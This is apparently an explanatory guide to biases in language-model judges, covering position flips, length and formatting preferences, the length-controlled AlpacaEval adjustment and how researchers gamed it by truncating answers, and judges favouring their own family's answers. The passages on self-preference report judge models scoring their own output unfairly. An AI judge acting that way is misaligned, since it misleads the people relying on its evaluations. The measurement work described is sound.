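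The distance from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table uses six judges to show how the measures diverge. Repeatability is agreement between reruns, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Distance from one half | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
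| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

The consistent but biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were the two most repeatable of the 17 and had the two largest distances from one half. MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but its distance from one half was only 0.020, so its flips may have gone in both directions or come from its lower repeatability.

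The distances should be read with some caution. If judges had to pick a winner, the distances could not exceed half the flip rate, but they do for nine of the 17 judges, and Qwen's exceeds its whole flip rate. Ties are a likely reason, since MT-Bench allows them. If the calculation counts a tie as a comparison the first answer didn't win, a judge that calls many ties will score below one half even with no preference for either slot. Norman and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties. The flip rates don't have this problem, and they still differ widely between judges.

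A judge's flip rate also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 20% of MT-Bench comparisons in Shi and colleagues' study but on 7.7% in Norman and colleagues'. The latter study used different pairs of answers, allowed ties and removed the randomness. On JudgeBench, the same model flipped on 25% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, probably because one answer in each JudgeBench pair is objectively better and these judges could usually tell which.

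Results from autumn 2026 show that low flip rates on familiar chat questions don't carry over to every task. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot replies containing advertisements. On average, 31% of their verdicts failed to reverse correctly after a swap, and the best judge failed on 24%. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested five judges of edited images. Swapping the two images changed which one the judge preferred in up to 60.9% of decisions, while asking again in the same order did so in 1.0% to 10.5%, so the order caused most of the reversals in the worst case.

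### Averaging the verdicts or calling disagreement a tie

A researcher who has verdicts from both orders can average them, so that a candidate that wins in one order and loses in the other gets half a win. The researcher can instead award a win only when both orders agree and call everything else a tie. If the judge must pick a winner and a tie counts as half a win, the two methods give the same win rate.

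Averaging and the stricter method differ when the judge can call a tie. If A wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives A three quarters of a win, while the stricter method gives it half. The stricter method discards the weak evidence for A that averaging keeps, which protects individual verdicts from the slot effect but makes small differences harder to detect.

Dropping the ties afterwards is the greater danger. In the earlier example, with an advantage of 0.4 and a slot effect of 0.8, assume the judge always repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. The better model then wins in both orders on 40% of questions and loses in both on 23%, and the verdict flips on the other 37%. Counting each flip as half a win gives 58.5%. Dropping the flips gives 40 ÷ 63, or about 63%, which overstates the true win rate of 59.9%. The remaining questions are those on which the judge had a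 strong preference, so they don't represent the whole set.

Calling a disagreement between the two orders a tie also hides whether the answers are equally good or the judge is choosing by position. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the judges were more than 95% confident in both verdicts on about three quarters of the pairs where the verdict flipped, so confidence can't identify the unreliable verdicts. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge would rate two answers equal. Letting the judge declare ties, and recording flips separately, distinguishes the two cases.

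Both methods require two calls per question. If more questions are available, the staff may get a more precise result by using the second call on a new question. In the same example, 200 questions judged in both orders give a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, while 400 questions judged once, with each model first on half of them, give about 2.3. Judging each question once still reveals the judge's overall position preference, but not which verdicts would flip if the order were swapped. The staff can estimate the flip rate by judging a small sample in both orders.

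### Preferences that survive a swap

A judge that always picked the longer answer would have a flip rate of zero and perfect position consistency. Swapping the order also doesn't change a judge's preference for headings and bullet points or for a particular model family. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the position term γ but not the length and affinity terms.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids any preference for the first or second answer, but Xu and colleagues found that judges can also favour a score because of where it appears in the rubric's list of options.

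Removing the slot effect doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. *DIAL* tested whether human votes on Chatbot Arena followed the ranking that 21 judges shared after the slot effect was removed. For non-English prompts, the test rejected this in every random split of the data where it could be calculated with all the training votes. The mismatch disappeared when the researchers fitted a separate judge ranking to those prompts, so the single ranking had hidden a difference between languages that balancing the order could not correct.

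## Length preference, tracking length and adjusting for it

Length is harder to deal with than position because a longer answer is sometimes better. A library user who asks about renewing a reserved book is helped if the reply also explains how to reserve it again, but not if it repeats the refusal in three different ways.

Length preference is how much a judge favors longer answers beyond what their quality justifies. To measure it, researchers have to change an answer's length without changing its quality, or get a separate, trusted measure of quality.

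### When a longer answer is a better one

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass, and assume that it rises with their sum. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, and it depends on factors such as correctness and consistency but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length.

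The split makes different predictions for padded and truncated answers. Suppose the library's reply takes 60 words to say that the book can't be renewed, when it is due and how to reserve it again. Padding the reply to 150 words with polite restatement adds no information and may lower its desirability, so the padded version should tie with the original or lose to it. Cutting the reply off after the refusal leaves it correct but removes the due date and the instructions for reserving the book, so the truncated version should lose. A judge is therefore right to prefer the original to the truncated version, but is rewarding length if it prefers the padded version to the original.

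Hu and colleagues ran similar tests with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times did not change its information mass, and the repeated version had a win rate below 50% against the original. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. The win rate rose when the prompt asked for comprehensive answers and fell when it asked for brief ones.

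GPT-4 therefore didn't reward crude repetition. But these tests don't isolate the effect of length, because an answer that appears three times in a row looks broken, and a request for detail changes what an answer covers as well as how long it is. Entropy also doesn't separate useful information from information nobody needed.

A plain correlation between length and score can overstate a judge's length preference, because longer answers usually have more content. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded answers against a rubric. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. However, half of the answer sheets came from a model that wrote about 520 characters per answer and half from one that wrote about 230, and the two groups' average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868.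 Within a question, the answers that covered more of the rubric's criteria were both longer and better.

This evidence comes from only two models, so it doesn't rule out a length preference. If the model that wrote more was otherwise slightly weaker, a bonus for length could have raised its average to match the other's. The result still shows that a correlation of 0.7 isn't enough to establish a length preference.

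### Padded and truncated control pairs

A control pair avoids this problem because its two answers differ in one feature and are meant to be equal in quality. Soumik (2026), whose study has the same title as Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions and then expand each answer with elaboration but no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. Five judges compared each pair and could call a tie.

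The score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference. Soumik also made 25 truncated pairs, each matching a full answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The full answers averaged 485 words. The middle column below gives the score when the judge had to reason step by step and grade both answers on five criteria, and saw them in both orders.

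| Judge | Padded pairs, plain instructions | Padded pairs, reasoning and rubric | Truncated pairs, full answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges recognised the complete answer in nearly every truncated pair, so they could tell when a short answer was missing something. They disagreed about padding. If Llama called no ties, its score of +0.44 means that it chose the longer answer in 72% of pairs. Its margin of 22 pairs is too large to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by six pairs, which chance could easily produce unless it called nearly all the other pairs ties.

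Length preference also depended on the judge's instructions. GPT-4o was neutral under the plain instructions and clearly favoured the longer answer under the elaborate ones. Step-by-step reasoning without the rubric had almost the same effect (+0.26). A length score therefore applies only to a judge with a particular set of instructions, and a team that rewrites the instructions has to measure it again.

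In 16 of the 50 control pairs, the "expansion" came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik credited each verdict to whichever answer was actually longer, so the scores code length correctly. But in those 16 pairs the shorter answer is a rewrite that may have lost content, so a judge could reasonably prefer the longer original. No human readers checked whether the added elaboration helped in the other 34 pairs, and an explanation can be clearer without adding facts. The experiments also date from spring 2025, and newer models have since succeeded all five judges. The scores are good evidence that judges differ in how they treat padding, but weaker evidence of how much any of them would reward pure filler.

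### Near-zero correlations on ordinary answers

Norman and colleagues reached a much more reassuring result with 21 judges, including several from early 2026. They correlated each judge's verdicts on pairs of MT-Bench answers with the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. A correlation of 1 would mean that verdicts followed length exactly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. The 21 correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. They conclude that validation under standard pairwise instructions no longer needs to prioritize length preference, though they caution that they tested only one set of instructions.

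Soumik tried to lengthen an answer without improving it, whereas Norman and colleagues used answers as the models wrote them. A near-zero correlation between length and score on ordinary answers doesn't establish that a judge ignores length. A judge that favors padded answers may show no correlation if few of the answers are padded, or if the longer ones happen to be worse and the two effects cancel. A judge with no length preference will still show a positive correlation if the better models in the set write more.

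The 21 correlations are also closer to zero than chance should allow. With 2,391 pairs, sampling noise typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 are within about 0.01 of zero. For comparison, the length coefficient that Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 on MT-Bench corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08.

One possible explanation is how the two orders were combined. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and answer A has 300 words while B has 100. In the original order, the length difference (first minus second) is +200 and the verdict is "first answer". After the swap, the shorter answer comes first, so the difference should become −200, and the verdict is "second answer". With this coding, length and verdict agree perfectly. If the length difference stays at +200 while the verdict changes to "second answer", the two orders cancel,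 and even this judge gets a correlation of zero.

Norman and colleagues don't say how they turned "A", "B" and "tie" into numbers or how they pooled the orders, so readers can't tell whether this happened. They plan to release every verdict, which would let others check. Until then, their result is weak evidence that recent judges have stopped rewarding length.

*MeditronFO* (2026) found a larger correlation on ordinary answers when it compared two medical models on 516 questions, with Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B as judges. The correlation between the strength of the judge's preference and the logarithm of the length ratio was 0.13 for one judge and 0.14 for the other, more than ten times the largest value in the MT-Bench study. With the logarithm, going from 100 words to 200 counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000, whereas a plain difference in words gives most weight to the longest answers.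 These correlations, too, may partly reflect better content in the longer answers.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by using trusted labels that identify the correct answer in each pair. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) compares the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer with its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second has a length bias of +15 points, provided that the groups are about equally difficult.

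If people have scored the same answers, the researcher can subtract the human score from the judge's score and test whether the difference rises with length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated data with a built-in length bias. The simulated human raters also gave longer texts higher marks, but length correlated more strongly with the judge's scores (0.56) than with theirs (0.38). The judge's score minus the human score rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (95% interval 0.15 to 0.32). The tutorial's earlier checks of the judge's consistency and its agreement with people did not detect the bias. Because the method uses human scores as the standard, it finds only the part of the judge's length preference that people don't share.

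### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Most evaluators don't have such labels for every comparison, so they adjust the judge's results statistically. The best-known method was introduced in 2024 for the AlpacaEval leaderboard, whose judge favored longer answers. The leaderboard used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Asking that model to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

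Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers had the same length as the baseline's. They start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = [θ(model) − θ(baseline)] + φ × tanh(d) + [ψ(model) − ψ(baseline)] × γ

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, the first few hundred extra words have a much larger effect than the next few hundred. The third term accounts for difficulty, since a model may do better against the baseline on some instructions than on others. In this term, γ is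 the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms measure how much that difficulty affects each model.

They estimate the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard together, and keep them fixed. They then fit the other terms for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change existing scores.

The adjustment sets d to zero for every instruction, which removes the length term, and averages the resulting win probabilities over the 805 instructions. Suppose a model has a general advantage of 0.2, φ is 0.5, and its answer to a typical instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.38 to the log-odds, bringing them to 0.58, which gives a win rate of 64%. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55%.

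The adjusted score was much harder to manipulate. Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give detail. Afterwards, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues define gameability as the normalised standard deviation of a model's win rate across concise, standard and verbose prompts, and it fell from 26% to 10%. The adjustment also changed some rankings a great deal. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

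After the adjustment for length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than the voters did. The evidence for the improvement is moderate, since the bootstrap p-value was 0.07.

The adjustment also made a new kind of manipulation possible. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The altered set had a raw win rate of 3.7% and an adjusted one of 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

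Ordinary length instructions can move the adjusted score as well. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits. As the limit varied, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from about 23% to 29%. The original Llama 3 8B scored 22.9% and the stronger Mistral Medium 28.6%, so changing the word limit alone could shift the score by about as much as the gap between those two models.

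Some of that movement may be legitimate, because a very tight limit forces a model to leave out things the reader needs, and adjusting the score for word count can't restore them. But the result means two prompts with different adjusted scores may still differ mainly in the length of the responses they produce.

### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

If longer answers win partly because they contain more, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for content. Hu and colleagues tested this against human votes. They had 25 people from the technology industry with expertise in language models compare GPT-4's answers under three prompts with the AlpacaEval baseline, and had GPT-4 judge the same comparisons.

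| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human one in all three cases. For the last prompt, people preferred the new answers two times out of three, but by the length-controlled score they were no better than the baseline. The judge doesn't seem to have rewarded detail more than people did, since the human win rate rose by 51 points from the concise prompt to the detailed one and the judge's raw win rate rose by 50. In this comparison, the adjustment removed a preference that the human raters shared.

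The method estimates what statisticians call a direct effect and was not meant to predict these votes. A change of prompt can affect the verdict by changing the answer's length or by changing other things about the answer, and the direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through length. The human raters saw the answers at their actual lengths, so their votes include both parts. Dubois and colleagues state that their score is for someone who wants to compare models as if they wrote equally long answers.

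The length-controlled win rate suits a researcher who wants to know which of two models is more capable, since anyone can ask either model to write more. It doesn't suit the library if the staff intend to use prompt B as it stands, because readers will then receive B's long answers, with whatever useful detail they contain. The staff would want to remove only the credit that the judge gives for length and readers would not. Neither the raw nor the length-controlled win rate isolates that credit.

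Even as an estimate of the direct effect, the adjusted score depends on the assumption that nothing else affecting the judge's score varies with length. This assumption often fails. If longer replies are also more complete, for example, the regression counts the effect of completeness as an effect of length. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes a case where the adjustment is hard to interpret. When researchers suppressed a feature in a Gemma model related to recognising people's feelings, GPT-4o's empathy score for the replies fell by 0.40. The replies also became shorter, and this judge gave higher scores to longer ones. With length and question held fixed, the fall was 0.13, and its interval included zero. The intervention may have done little beyond shortening the replies. Or the replies may have been shorter because the empathetic sentences were gone, in which case the adjustment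 removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Experiments that vary length by prompting have the same difficulty, because the prompt changes content as well as length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. The median response was about three to four times as long with the detailed prompt as with the concise one, and both models scored higher. The slope of score against length combines the effects of extra length and extra content. The study used this slope to adjust the scores of ten models, but treats the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, a test of how far the conclusions depend on length, rather than as corrected scores.

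Some benchmarks adjust scores for length at a fixed rate instead of using a regression. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of medical questions, deducts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows the effect on a comparison of two recent models.

| Model | Raw score | Length-adjusted score | Average length implied by the two scores |
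|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | about 5,500 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | about 3,100 characters |

Claude Opus 5 leads by 5.6 points before the length adjustment and trails by 1.3 after it. Its answers are about 2,350 characters longer, so a penalty above 2.4 points per 1,000 characters erases its lead. A penalty slightly lower than the benchmark's would have left Opus ahead. HealthBench Hard, a related set of questions, uses a penalty of 7.84 points, so there is no agreed standard.

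Short answers can also score poorly on these questions. *MDIA* (2026) reports that its own answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they left out required content. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68.

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by making the answers similar in length before the judge sees them. Hu and colleagues prepared baseline answers in five length ranges, up to 1,000 words, and compared each new answer with a baseline from its own range. The judge's win rate was then within about one point of the human win rate for all three prompts. The method needs a good baseline answer at every length, and there may not be one. GPT-4's answers of 800 to 1,000 words did slightly worse against the original baseline than its answers of 600 to 800 words.

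Restricting the analysis to pairs of answers with similar lengths takes less work but may leave too few pairs. In the *MeditronFO* comparison of two medical models, this restriction lowered the win rate from 58.8% to 56.9% under one judge and from 52.8% to 48.1% under the other. The paper also compared specially trained models with the models they were built from, and four of the trained models typically wrote 2.4 to 3.9 times as much. Only 6 to 50 questions per comparison had answers of similar length, which was too few to support a conclusion.

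The task can also specify the length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no correct length without context. A request for information about a tennis player could call for three sentences on a phone or several pages in a briefing. Its benchmark therefore adds a word limit to each instruction, and an answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. The library could do the same, since its staff know how much text fits in the chat window.

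### A routine for tracking length

For every question, the staff first log the number of words in each candidate's answer, leaving out any reasoning hidden from readers. They then report the median length for each candidate and the median ratio between the two candidates' lengths. They should log lengths for every version of a prompt, because answers can get longer when staff repeatedly choose the version that scores best.

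Next they plot the win rate against the difference in length. The table below shows the win rate by length difference for the library's 200 questions, using invented figures that add up to the earlier totals.

| B's answer compared with A's | Median length ratio | Questions | B wins | Ties | A wins | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20% | 1.0 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50.0% |
| 20% to 100% longer | 1.5 | 90 | 47 | 13 | 30 | 59.4% |
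| More than twice as long | 2.5 | 60 | 37 | 7 | 16 | 67.5% |
| All questions | 1.5 | 200 | 104 | 30 | 66 | 59.5% |

B has no advantage where the answers are similar in length, and its win rate rises as its answers get longer. A simplified version of the AlpacaEval adjustment fits a straight line to B's log-odds of winning in the three groups, against the logarithm of the length ratio. The line gives B a win rate of about 51% at equal length, and each doubling of the ratio adds about 0.55 to its log-odds of winning. The 95% interval for the win rate at equal length is wide, from about 40% to 61%, because only a quarter of the questions have answers of similar length.

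The table can't show whether the judge is rewarding length or content, so the staff add padded control pairs. They have a model pad A's answers to about twice their length without adding information, and a librarian removes any pair in which the padding made the answer more or less useful. The judge then compares the remaining 150 pairs in both orders. Padding often adds headings and lists, so the padded copy should keep the original's formatting. A few truncated pairs are also worth including, to check that a judge that doesn't favour padding can still recognise a missing step.

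Suppose the padded answers win 150 of the 300 verdicts, tie 60 and lose 90. Counting each tie as half a win, their win rate is 60% (interval about 53% to 67%). In log-odds this is 0.41, about three quarters of the 0.55 associated with a doubling of length in the real comparison, so padding alone could produce most of B's gain from length. Subtracting the padding effect, in proportion to how much longer B's answers are, leaves B with a win rate of about 53%. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the judge rewards filler and ordinary extra text at the same rate.

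The staff then report the raw and adjusted results side by side, both calculated from the same answers and verdicts, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does for the benchmark Arena-Hard. The adjustment doesn't change any individual verdict, so any difference between the two results comes from how length is treated. The library's report would give 59.5% raw, 51% at equal length and 60% for padding.

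If the raw and length-adjusted results favour the same candidate, length is unlikely to explain the ranking. On AlpacaEval, for example, all three of Ayyagari's judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers, which could have explained its win, but it also won under two versions of length control. Ayyagari treats a comparison between Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.5 as confounded by length, because Opus's answers were about 43% shorter.

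The library's results disagree, and padding alone wins comparisons, so the staff have no good evidence that B is better. This doesn't show that the prompts are equal. The staff could repeat the comparison with the same word limit for both prompts, or ask librarians to judge the answers to the 60 questions where B's answer was more than twice as long as A's.

If the padded answers had won only 50% of the time, that would show that the judge doesn't reward filler, so it probably preferred B's longer answers for their content. The raw 59.5% would then be the better guide to a prompt that the staff plan to use unchanged. They would still have to decide whether readers on a phone want answers of that length, because the judge's choices don't measure that.

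When one candidate's answers are longer on every question, no pairs of equal length exist, so the length-adjusted figure is an extrapolation beyond the data. The staff should then report that the comparison can't separate quality from length, and generate new answers with the same length limit for both candidates.

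## Formatting and self-preference

After evaluators swap the order of the answers and match their lengths, a judge can still favour an answer for its headings and bullet points, or because it resembles the judge's own writing.

### Markdown and plain prose

Markdown formats text with ordinary characters. A hash sign makes a heading, an asterisk makes a bullet point, and two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. Some models use Markdown in nearly every answer, and a one-line instruction in a prompt can turn it on or off.

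Alongside the padded answers, Soumik tested 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. The same five judges compared each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

| Judge | All 50 pairs | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
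| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

For every judge except Llama, this preference was stronger than the preference for padded answers under the same plain instructions. It is also large enough to reverse a clear difference in quality. Claude's score of +0.68 means that markdown won 84% of the time when the content was the same (1.66 in log-odds). Suppose a prose answer would win 70% of the time on content alone (0.85 in log-odds). If the two effects simply add, its log-odds against a markdown answer are 0.85 − 1.66 = −0.81, which is a win rate of only 31%.

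GPT-4o's overall score of +0.10 is close to neutral because it averages a preference for markdown in mathematics with a preference for prose in creative writing. The score for each topic is rough, since it comes from ten pairs. Still, the scores suggest that some of the preference is legitimate, because numbered steps help a reader follow a calculation but do little for a short story.

To find out whether people share the preference, two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, read 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83% and Llama 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human figure.

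Llama's 73% understates how far it leaned towards markdown, because it chose prose in only 3% of pairs and presumably called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives markdown a win rate of 85%. But Llama's score is +0.70 on these 30 pairs against +0.40 on the full set, so the sample may not be typical.

Soumik gives the human figure a margin of 13 percentage points, and even the top of that range, 70%, is well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models. But the margin covers only the uncertainty from the small number of choices, not differences between readers. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of pairs, about as often as two people choosing independently would. One of the two had also designed the study, and randomising the order couldn't hide which answer had the headings.

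The 30 pairs are therefore good evidence that three judges liked markdown much more than these two people did, but weak evidence about readers in general. There are also too few pairs to show whether readers want markdown for some topics and prose for others.

The annotators saw headings and bold type, whereas a language model reads the hash signs and asterisks that produce them. The library's staff should check whether their chat window displays markdown as formatting. If it doesn't, readers will see stray asterisks in the answers that the judge rewards.

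Formatting is easier to equalise than length, because a program can strip the formatting marks from both answers before the judge sees them. Soumik recommends doing this when comparing models. The result then applies to the answers as plain text. If the staff plan to publish formatted answers, they also need to know how readers respond to the formatting. Stripping the marks may also make a large table hard to follow.

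### When the judge's own family may be better

A judge that often picks answers from its own family may be biased, or those answers may be better, and it is impossible to tell which from the verdicts alone. The same-family estimate for GPT-4 on MT-Bench has this problem, and so do Soumik's pairs of answers from Gemini and Claude. Both models received matching instructions about depth and style, but nothing ensured that their answers were equally accurate or complete.

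A very high rate of self-selection doesn't settle the question by itself. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) ran 8,000 comparisons of definitions from five English dictionaries and four language models. The same four models acted as judges, without being told the definitions' sources. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points for the most extreme judge. The judges also preferred the definition shown first 65.7% of the time and agreed modestly with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.357, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

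A preference for longer text can't easily explain the result, because the models' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries'. Hiding the sources rules out a reaction to a brand name, but the judge could still respond to a model's style, and the definitions may differ in quality. To measure self-preference, researchers need a way to hold quality fixed.

### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to do this without human labels. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

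Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had each model judge pairs of equal-quality answers written by other models, chose one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the model picked the target both times.

self-preference = share for its own answers − share for target answers by others

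LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Its self-preference is the difference, +0.307. The last column below converts the scores to win rates by counting each flipped verdict as half a win. This conversion assumes that a judge flips its verdict equally often on its own answers and on other models' answers.

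| Judge | Own answer picked twice | Baseline | Self-preference | Approximate win rate of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 65% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 27% |

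Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to zero. Seven of the 20 were poor judges in general, picking the better answer in fewer than 80 of 100 pairs where the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Most of the 13 better judges still weren't neutral about their own answers. Six favoured them by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

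The results depend on whether the paired answers were equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. With scores this noisy, a strong model's answer that ties with a weak model's is probably somewhat underrated. Strong models could then favor their own answers, and weak models reject theirs, because of real differences in quality. This can't explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote high-quality answers and had the most negative self-preference score. Yang and colleagues also found no clear linear relationship between a model's average quality and its self-preference.

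To check the pairs against human judgment, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groups agreed with the scoring models' labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable because the sample concentrated on close cases, but it still leaves disagreement on about one pair in five.

Yang and colleagues' baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for a certain style, though they intended it to. In the pairs written by other models, each answer is equally likely to be the target, so a consistent judge picks the target about half the time, whatever its preferences. The baseline is therefore half the judge's consistency rate. It corrects for verdicts that flip with the order of the answers, but a judge that both prefers and writes bullet points will still get a positive score. For someone comparing models, this is as harmful as a judge favouring itself,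 because the judge's own model gains an advantage either way.

The scores also don't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from related models. The breakdown by task is unreliable, since one of the paper's tables gives a model +0.86 for text generation and another gives the same model +0.34.

### Quality set by people or by tests

Trusted labels control for quality more directly. If a judge passes a larger share of wrong answers from its own model family than from others, better quality can't be the reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this kind of inflation, but a judge may pass those answers only because it makes the same mistakes.

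Work without a single correct answer needs human graders. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a design task from the October round in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph and an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard.

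Researchers could use grades like these to test a judge for self-preference. If a model judged its own cluttered graph to be better than the designer's, for example, the quality of its work couldn't justify the choice. But because the designer is a person, a judge that favoured all AI-made work would make the same choice. Such a bias would distort any comparison between AI and human work, but it wouldn't necessarily favour one AI model over another.

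### When every judge grades every model

Researchers can also compare how a judge rates its own answers with how other judges rate them. If a family's answers are better, judges from other families should also prefer them. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and judge one another's answers, producing 450,000 verdicts. GPT-4o's win rate was 42% when the other models judged but only 26% when it judged itself. For GLM-4-Flash, a small model from Zhipu AI, the figures were 18% and 34%.

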